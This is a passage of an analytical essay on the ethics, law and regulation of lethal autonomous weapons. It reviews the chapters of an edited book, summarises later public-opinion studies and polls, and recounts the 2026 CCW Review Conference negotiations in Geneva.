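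Leveringhaus is a moderate critic. He rejects the UN Secretary-General's description of autonomous weapons as "morally repugnant" and thinks the usual arguments about responsibility and dignity fail, since an artillery shell also kills whoever is in the wrong place. But he fears that governments will use them for small secret attacks that escape public scrutiny, which is uncomfortably close to what Phillips's imagined system does. He also asks how anyone would switch off an autonomous submarine on the high seas once the war was over. His charge of recklessness applies much less to a simple weapon like the Harpy, because he counts a system as autonomous partly because it is less predictable than an automatic one.

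In *Blind Brains and Moral Machines*, Nicholas Evans (2021) finds it odd that engineers who want machines to decide better than people take the human brain as their model. He distinguishes mistakes caused by bad judgement from those caused by bad information. A soldier who shoots a man he can plainly see is holding a shovel has judged badly. If he mistakes the shovel for a rifle at dusk, he has bad information, but we may still blame him if he should have looked again. Evans argues that we should judge machines in the same way. They may in principle make better judgements than humans from the same information, but whether they can be designed to avoid acting on bad information is an open question, and the answer affects who should be liable.

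### What a weapon would have to know

Kate Devitt's chapter offers a way to judge when the information is good enough. It draws on epistemology, the study of knowledge, and she says she is not arguing for or against autonomous weapons. On the traditional account, knowledge is true belief held on good grounds. Suppose a soldier sees Médecins Sans Frontières helping a man, concludes that the man is a civilian and happens to be right. Devitt would say that the soldier does not know this, because the organisation helps fighters too and the soldier was right only by luck. In her view, the protection of civilians should not depend on luck.

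Devitt applies the same test to a drone that normally has three ways of identifying a target: its own software classifies what the camera sees, a human operator checks it, and other intelligence confirms it. If the enemy knocks out communications, the drone has only its camera and software left. It may still identify the target correctly, but Devitt says it might no longer have sufficient grounds to know, and so might have to withdraw. Her position is more cautious than that of MacIntosh, who would sometimes send out a weapon with no radio link at all. A rule requiring withdrawal would deprive armies of one of the main things they want from autonomy, a weapon that can keep fighting when the enemy jams its signals.

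Devitt imagines a soldier in a tank who is aiming at a military building when her usually reliable data feed shows civilians in front of it. An enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence there are civilians there. Her belief is true and reasonable, but on a proposal by the philosopher Robert Nozick it isn't knowledge, because she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. A designer could test a weapon for this problem by checking whether it stops detecting a fighter who is no longer there, including when someone is trying to fool it.

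Often not even the makers of an AI system can explain how it reached a decision. Devitt thinks they can still test whether it is reliable, much as people can check a thermometer against the temperature. For low-risk tasks such as navigation, she would let a drone act on probabilities. Before it targets anyone with lethal intent, she wants "appropriate human input and control", and she wants the drone to have what the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls reflective knowledge, which includes an understanding of where a belief came from. For example, someone with reflective knowledge that two fighters are in an abandoned building can point to earlier surveillance, footprints that match the enemy's boots and steam coming from a window.

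Devitt asks how competent such a drone would have to be before anyone sent it to war, but she doesn't set a figure. One would be hard to set, because the proportion of civilians among the people a machine picks out depends on where it is used. In an invented example, a machine that correctly classifies 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians watches a town of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. It identifies 99 of the fighters but also mistakes 99 of the 9,900 civilians for fighters, so half of the people it picks out are civilians. At a base where nearly everyone is a fighter, the same machine would rarely pick out a civilian. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article from 2024, criticises opponents of the weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure. The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to a manufacturer who advertises a single accuracy figure.

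### Who gets to check

Outsiders can apply a standard like Devitt's only if they can see the evidence. Steven Barela and Avery Plaw call for transparency in the title of their chapter, "Programming Precision? Requiring Robust Transparency for AWS". American practice may help explain why. The Pentagon's 2012 directive provides for senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development or fielding. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), a spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed this review. When civil society groups asked again at a briefing in January 2023, an official said he could not comment on individual systems. With so little information, people outside the government can do little to check a claim of precision, though publishing every test result would also show enemies a weapon's weaknesses.

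Barela and Plaw ask for transparency about autonomous weapons. In *Enforced Transparency*, Krishnan (2021) calls for transparency between countries and about AI development more widely. He thinks autonomous weapons pose much the same challenge for arms control as biological weapons. Weapons that use deep learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following programmed rules, could be unpredictable and uncontrollable. He wants safety and design standards for AI, measures to build trust between states, and a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

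The comparison with biology works well for shared knowledge, because laboratories that make vaccines and those that make weapons need to know many of the same things, as do developers of civilian and military AI. It works less well for loss of control, because a germ can multiply and spread, while a robot eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition.

The record of the Biological Weapons Convention is not encouraging either. The treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. This is a good reason to want controls on autonomous weapons to be enforced, but that would mean letting foreigners examine military software, which few governments would accept.

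### Procedures and principles

In *Proposing a Regional Normative Framework*, Austin Wyatt and Jai Galliott (2021) look for something that states could agree on sooner. They observe that the Geneva talks have slowed while the technology has sped up, and suggest that the members of a regional security group agree on common procedures and channels for calming a crisis before anyone demonstrates a truly autonomous weapon. Their models are guidelines that Southeast Asian states had recently adopted for encounters between military aircraft and between ships. If two countries' armed drones met over disputed water, each government would then know how the other's machine ought to behave and whom to call. This is a practical answer to the danger of machines starting a fight that nobody chose, but it would not bind a rival outside the group or protect civilians once a war had begun.

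*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* ends with a chapter by M. L. Cummings on the human role in designing and deploying these weapons, and on how people and computers should divide the work. Design matters here because operators can use only the controls and information that designers give them.

Galliott's chapter on ethical principles is the most accommodating of these proposals. *Taming the Killer Robot*, by Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, gives the fullest related account, a list of eleven principles. Several are broad, such as avoiding unjust bias, respecting the environment and letting military personnel flourish. Others would affect engineering directly, such as keeping a record of the human input to each system, including its training data, and building weapons that fail safely, for example by shutting down when they detect damage. Galliott and colleagues cite a 2007 friendly-fire accident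 in which an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers.

They insist that people remain accountable for the weapons, but do not think this always requires a human in or on the loop at the moment of attack. They are stricter than Devitt in wanting people to be able to analyse and understand every decision a military AI makes. Software that nobody could explain would therefore be unacceptable, even for flying the drone, and even if it passed all its tests.

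Galliott and colleagues admit that principles are not enough without rules, training and tests. They trust the armed forces of democratic countries to supply these because, they say, such forces already test new technology thoroughly before adopting it. They would prefer international standards for safety certificates, perhaps from the United Nations. Failing that, they would let allied militaries write the criteria together, which would mean that the buyers of the weapons decide what counts as safe.

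## Reception, public attitudes and the treaty talks since 2021

Scholarly reviews of the book are hard to find. Its clearest traces in later writing are in work by its own contributors, such as Leveringhaus and Baker, which is thin evidence of influence because most academics build on their own work. The debate has continued, and some opponents of autonomous weapons now make arguments that the book's defenders would find harder to answer.

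### Later arguments against the weapons

The claim that machines cannot obey the law of war becomes harder to defend as software improves. In *Programmed to Obey*, the Israeli law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may be more precise than soldiers and better at following the law. They still object to the weapons, because the law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to. A soldier may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy or let him live, whereas an autonomous weapon would systematically use force to the full extent that the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky regard the freedom to hold back as part of human dignity and of what keeps war humane.

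This conflicts directly with MacIntosh's view that a pang of compassion is no reason to stop an attack if the commander foresaw it. MacIntosh could reply that a commander can be merciful in advance, by programming the weapon to spare anyone who is asleep. The weapon would then use less force than the law allows, but only in the kinds of case that somebody had thought of. A better reply may be that soldiers who are free to use less force than the law permits are also able to use more. Whether their discretion saves lives overall depends on how often they use it for mercy rather than cruelty.

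Shany and Shereshevsky also discuss software that recommends targets but leaves the decision to a human. Critics of such systems say that people defer too readily to a machine's recommendations. If so, having the machine advise soldiers is less of a compromise than it seems, because a soldier who approves whatever the software recommends exercises little judgment.

The main conclusion of Paddy Walker's book *War Without Oversight* (2025) is that "truly unsupervised" weapons are neither practical nor feasible for military use, according to Hamilton and Wood's *Book Review* for the Australian Army's research centre. Walker thinks no single set of rules can prepare a machine for the uncertainty of a battlefield. He argues that engineers could not build software that interpreted its surroundings well enough without unacceptable sacrifices in quality, legality and safety. He adds that armies are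 reluctant to adopt unproven technology and that enemies will find countermeasures.

Much of this is a forecast about what engineers cannot build, which is risky when AI is improving so quickly. But Walker also argues that unsupervised weapons would fail to meet legal and operational expectations even if engineers could build them.

Hamilton and Wood object to Walker's statement that these weapons hand the decision to kill to a computer. They say practitioners think the machine merely carries out the commander's decision to deploy it, which is close to McFarland's view that designers and planners control a weapon in advance. They also object that Walker does not explain how anyone would measure compliance with the legal requirement he wants for meaningful human control, or why one signatory to a treaty should trust another. They add that Walker does not show that existing law is inadequate.

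### How people judge machines that kill

Asaro's argument from the Martens clause depends partly on whether the public conscience rejects killing by machine. Some of the book's contributors have studied what people think, though mostly by asking about particular decisions.

In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, their draft for the 2014 conference, Scheutz and Malle report an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants read about a coal mine where a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes. A repairman, or in another version a repair robot, can send the train onto a side rail, where it will kill a miner working alone, but the collision will slow the train and save the four on board. Participants learned what the repairman or robot did, said whether it was morally wrong and rated the blame from 0 to 100.

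Of those who read that the train was diverted, 36% called the decision wrong, while only 16% of the others called it wrong to do nothing. Average blame was 41.6 for diverting the train and 21.5 for doing nothing. Whether a human or a robot made the decision made no significant difference.

In an earlier experiment by the same research group, 49% called it wrong for a human to divert the train, but only 13% called it wrong for a robot. The single miner's death in that story was supposed to be a side effect of saving the others, whereas in the new story it was the means of saving them. Scheutz and Malle think this may explain the change in results. But they admit that some participants could have read the earlier story either way, and that the new one put more stress on the lives saved.

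Participants judged both versions, and the order affected their answers too. Only 14% of those who judged the human first thought it wrong for him to do nothing, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot. Scheutz and Malle suggest that people expect a machine to be passive and then expect better of a human. Each of these groups had only about fifty people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, if the order of two questions can change answers this much, a single survey result is a poor guide to the public conscience. The robot in the story also repairs railway lines, and the person it kills is a colleague, so the experiment bears only indirectly on weapons.

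In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz used a scenario closer to war in three studies of 720, 549 and 556 people, funded by the US Office of Naval Research. In the scenario, adapted from the film *Eye in the Sky*, commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists planning a suicide bombing, but a child is in the blast zone. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI program then launches the missile or cancels the strike.

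In the second and third studies, the researchers asked what the pilot or machine should do. About 83% wanted the human to launch the missile, 83% the AI, and 80% the drone. So people applied much the same standard to all three, but they judged the actual decisions differently. In the first study, 15% thought the pilot was wrong to launch, while 28% thought the machines were. When the strike was cancelled, 26% thought the pilot was wrong and 20% thought the machines were.

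Malle and colleagues think people excuse the pilot for launching because he is following orders, and are less willing to see a machine as part of the chain of command. In the third study, they called the drone "autonomous" only once, and the difference in blame between human and machine was no longer statistically significant. When the pilot had full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from more than 20 points to 8.5, though this result narrowly missed significance.

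The people whom the researchers excluded from the analysis may be the most interesting for the Martens clause. In the first study, 29% denied that the AI could be a moral agent and 51% denied that the drone could, with comments such as "it's a machine". The researchers excluded them because the study asked people to judge the machine morally. Some may agree with Asaro that a machine should never make such a decision. Others may only have meant that blaming a drone makes no more sense than blaming a missile. The researchers didn't ask whether commanders should have let a machine decide, which is the question a ban would settle.

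The published chapter, *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021), has the same title as the draft but covers several studies and has a different overall finding. Malle and Scheutz report that people impose the same norms on humans and machines when asked what each should do, but judge them differently once they know what each did. People find justifications for the pilot because they can imagine being him, which they cannot do with the machine. Malle and Scheutz conclude that machines will have to explain their decisions if people are to accept them. Such explanations might help with a public that reads about a strike in the news, but they seem less likely to help with the resentment that worries Ohlin, among people living where the missiles land.

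In their chapter, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka survey Australian officer cadets. Cadets are a sensible group to ask about how future officers will work with autonomous systems, but they have chosen a military career, so their opinions cannot represent the public's.

### What the polls can support

Opinion polls bear more directly on Asaro's question. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 39% strongly opposed robotic weapons that choose their own targets, and another 16% somewhat opposed them. In a 2021 survey by Human Rights Watch, the figures were 41.9% and 19.4%, so about 61% were opposed. Of these opponents, 66.2% gave as a reason that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. They made up about 41% of everyone surveyed.

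A majority opposed the weapons in both surveys, but only a large minority gave the reason that Asaro's argument depends on. People can also oppose autonomous weapons because they distrust the software or oppose war in general. Those who distrust the software might change their minds if it improved.

One reply to Sparrow's argument from public revulsion uses the example of a nation at war whose religion holds that copper contaminates the soul, and which asks its enemies not to use copper in their ammunition. If other ammunition works equally well, the enemies have some reason to agree. But that reason is too weak if copper would end the war sooner and with much less suffering. On this view, revulsion at killer robots is a reason not to use them, but it is outweighed when they would save lives.

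The reply assumes that the robots would save lives, which the two sides dispute. If they were no better than soldiers at sparing civilians, a weak reason against them might be enough. The strength of public feeling therefore can't be assessed entirely separately from the accuracy of the weapons.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Governments have become much more willing to support a treaty. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to conclude one by 2026. The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024 and 164 to 6 a year later, according to Owuamanam's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026). But the resolutions are not binding, and a single state can still block a treaty in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

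By March 2026 the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts expected states to miss the deadline, ThePrint reported. The group's draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". This wording is looser than a fixed requirement of human approval, because a government can argue that very little supervision is appropriate in, say, a naval battle.

The experts agreed on a text in September. Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that 76 states wanted to move to negotiations at that point, 70 of them parties to the CCW.

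The CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide whether to negotiate. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

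*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the proposal shrank, but it is partisan. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets to show that they had not agreed on them. On Friday, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that Løvold says nobody really understood.

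Supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions during the night. They first accepted, in place of the protocol, an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", then dropped that presumption. At about 2 a.m., the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

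The 128 parties agreed to draw up an instrument by consensus over the next two years. They did not decide whether it would be binding or what it would require. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the process should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which lawful weapons states can regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

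Campaigners called the result watered down, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty. The result goes a little further than the experts' previous task, which was to develop elements of an instrument. But a government that wants no binding rules can accept two more years of talks and still veto the outcome.

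Jevglevskaja and Liivoja complain that the Geneva talks included too little discussion of the weapons' benefits. Even if they are right, the states that expect to benefit from the weapons still got most of what they wanted.

### Whether a treaty is needed, and whether states can get one

The campaigners' main argument in 2026 was for acting early. The ICRC cites the early ban on blinding lasers and argues that autonomous weapons will be much harder to control once armies have deployed them widely. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja reply that the harm from lasers was easier to predict. That is a reason to be careful about what a treaty prohibits, but a weaker reason to delay one, because the weapons could be common by the time there is better evidence of harm.

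In a guest post on the ICRC's blog, Owuamanam, a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, argued more broadly that states should ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can reliably predict or control, along with any designed to target people, and strictly regulate the rest. He compared autonomous weapons to poison, which he said states banned because its users cannot predict or limit whom it kills.

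The comparison supports a ban on unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC also wants prohibited. It gives much less support to a ban on weapons that reliably attack only enemy soldiers. Owuamanam's case for banning those relies on the claim that taking a life requires a conscience, which is a version of the argument from dignity.

He also argues that poorer countries will suffer most from weapons they cannot build or resist. He writes that armed drones have spread from fewer than ten countries in 2010 to more than forty, and that more than 65 armed groups have drones of some kind. He expects autonomous weapons to spread the same way. If he is right, powerful states have a selfish reason to want limits, since their advantage may not last. The spread to armed groups would also make a treaty harder to enforce, because these groups do not sign treaties.

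Proposals like these are narrower than the total ban that the book's first part mainly attacks. They could allow an autonomous gun that protects a ship from missiles, under strict rules. Owuamanam's proposal would ban MacIntosh's sentry gun because it targets people, so that example is still relevant. But his argument for the gun on an aircraft carrier is no longer an objection to the campaigners' position unless they would also ban weapons aimed at missiles and aircraft.

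Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed to Article 8 of the CCW as a route to a treaty. Under it, a state can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol, and a negotiating conference must follow if a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree. The 70 parties that favoured negotiations in September would be enough if all of them were willing to go ahead over Russian and American objections. Some observers and former military officers would consider leaving the CCW.

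States have made treaties outside the CCW before, on landmines and cluster munitions, and the ICRC counts both as successes. But the United States and Russia joined neither, and several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major military powers could still make the weapons less acceptable and restrain the states that signed, but it would do little to restrain the armies that currently have the most reason to use them.

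### Autonomous weapons in use

Some of the book's predictions can now be compared with events, though the evidence is patchy. In Libya in 2020, a loitering munition reportedly attacked retreating fighters without a human approving the particular strike. This is often cited as the first use of an autonomous weapon against people. By November 2026, reports of autonomous weapons had also come from Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. According to ABC News, activists said that drones able to strike independently had been used in some cases but that armies had not deployed them widely.

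This fits what Baker expected in 2022, that autonomous weapons would play little more than a supporting role for some time. It fits less well with Phillips's expectation that the states able to build them would be large, stable democracies. A drone that can find its own target may be much easier to make than the war-starting system he imagined.

Hamilton and Wood, drawing on Walker's book, note that armies in Ukraine have used autonomy largely to make equipment less dependent on radio links that the enemy can disrupt. MacIntosh argued for doing without such links because they can be hacked, whereas jamming only cuts off the operator's control. The war supports his practical point that links are a weakness, but it doesn't show that removing them is morally better, because armies have a reason to do so even when it puts more civilians at risk.

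Reports of autonomous strikes also do not show whether the weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. Researchers would have to compare autonomous strikes with human-controlled ones against similar targets in similar places, using records that armies at war have good reason to keep secret.
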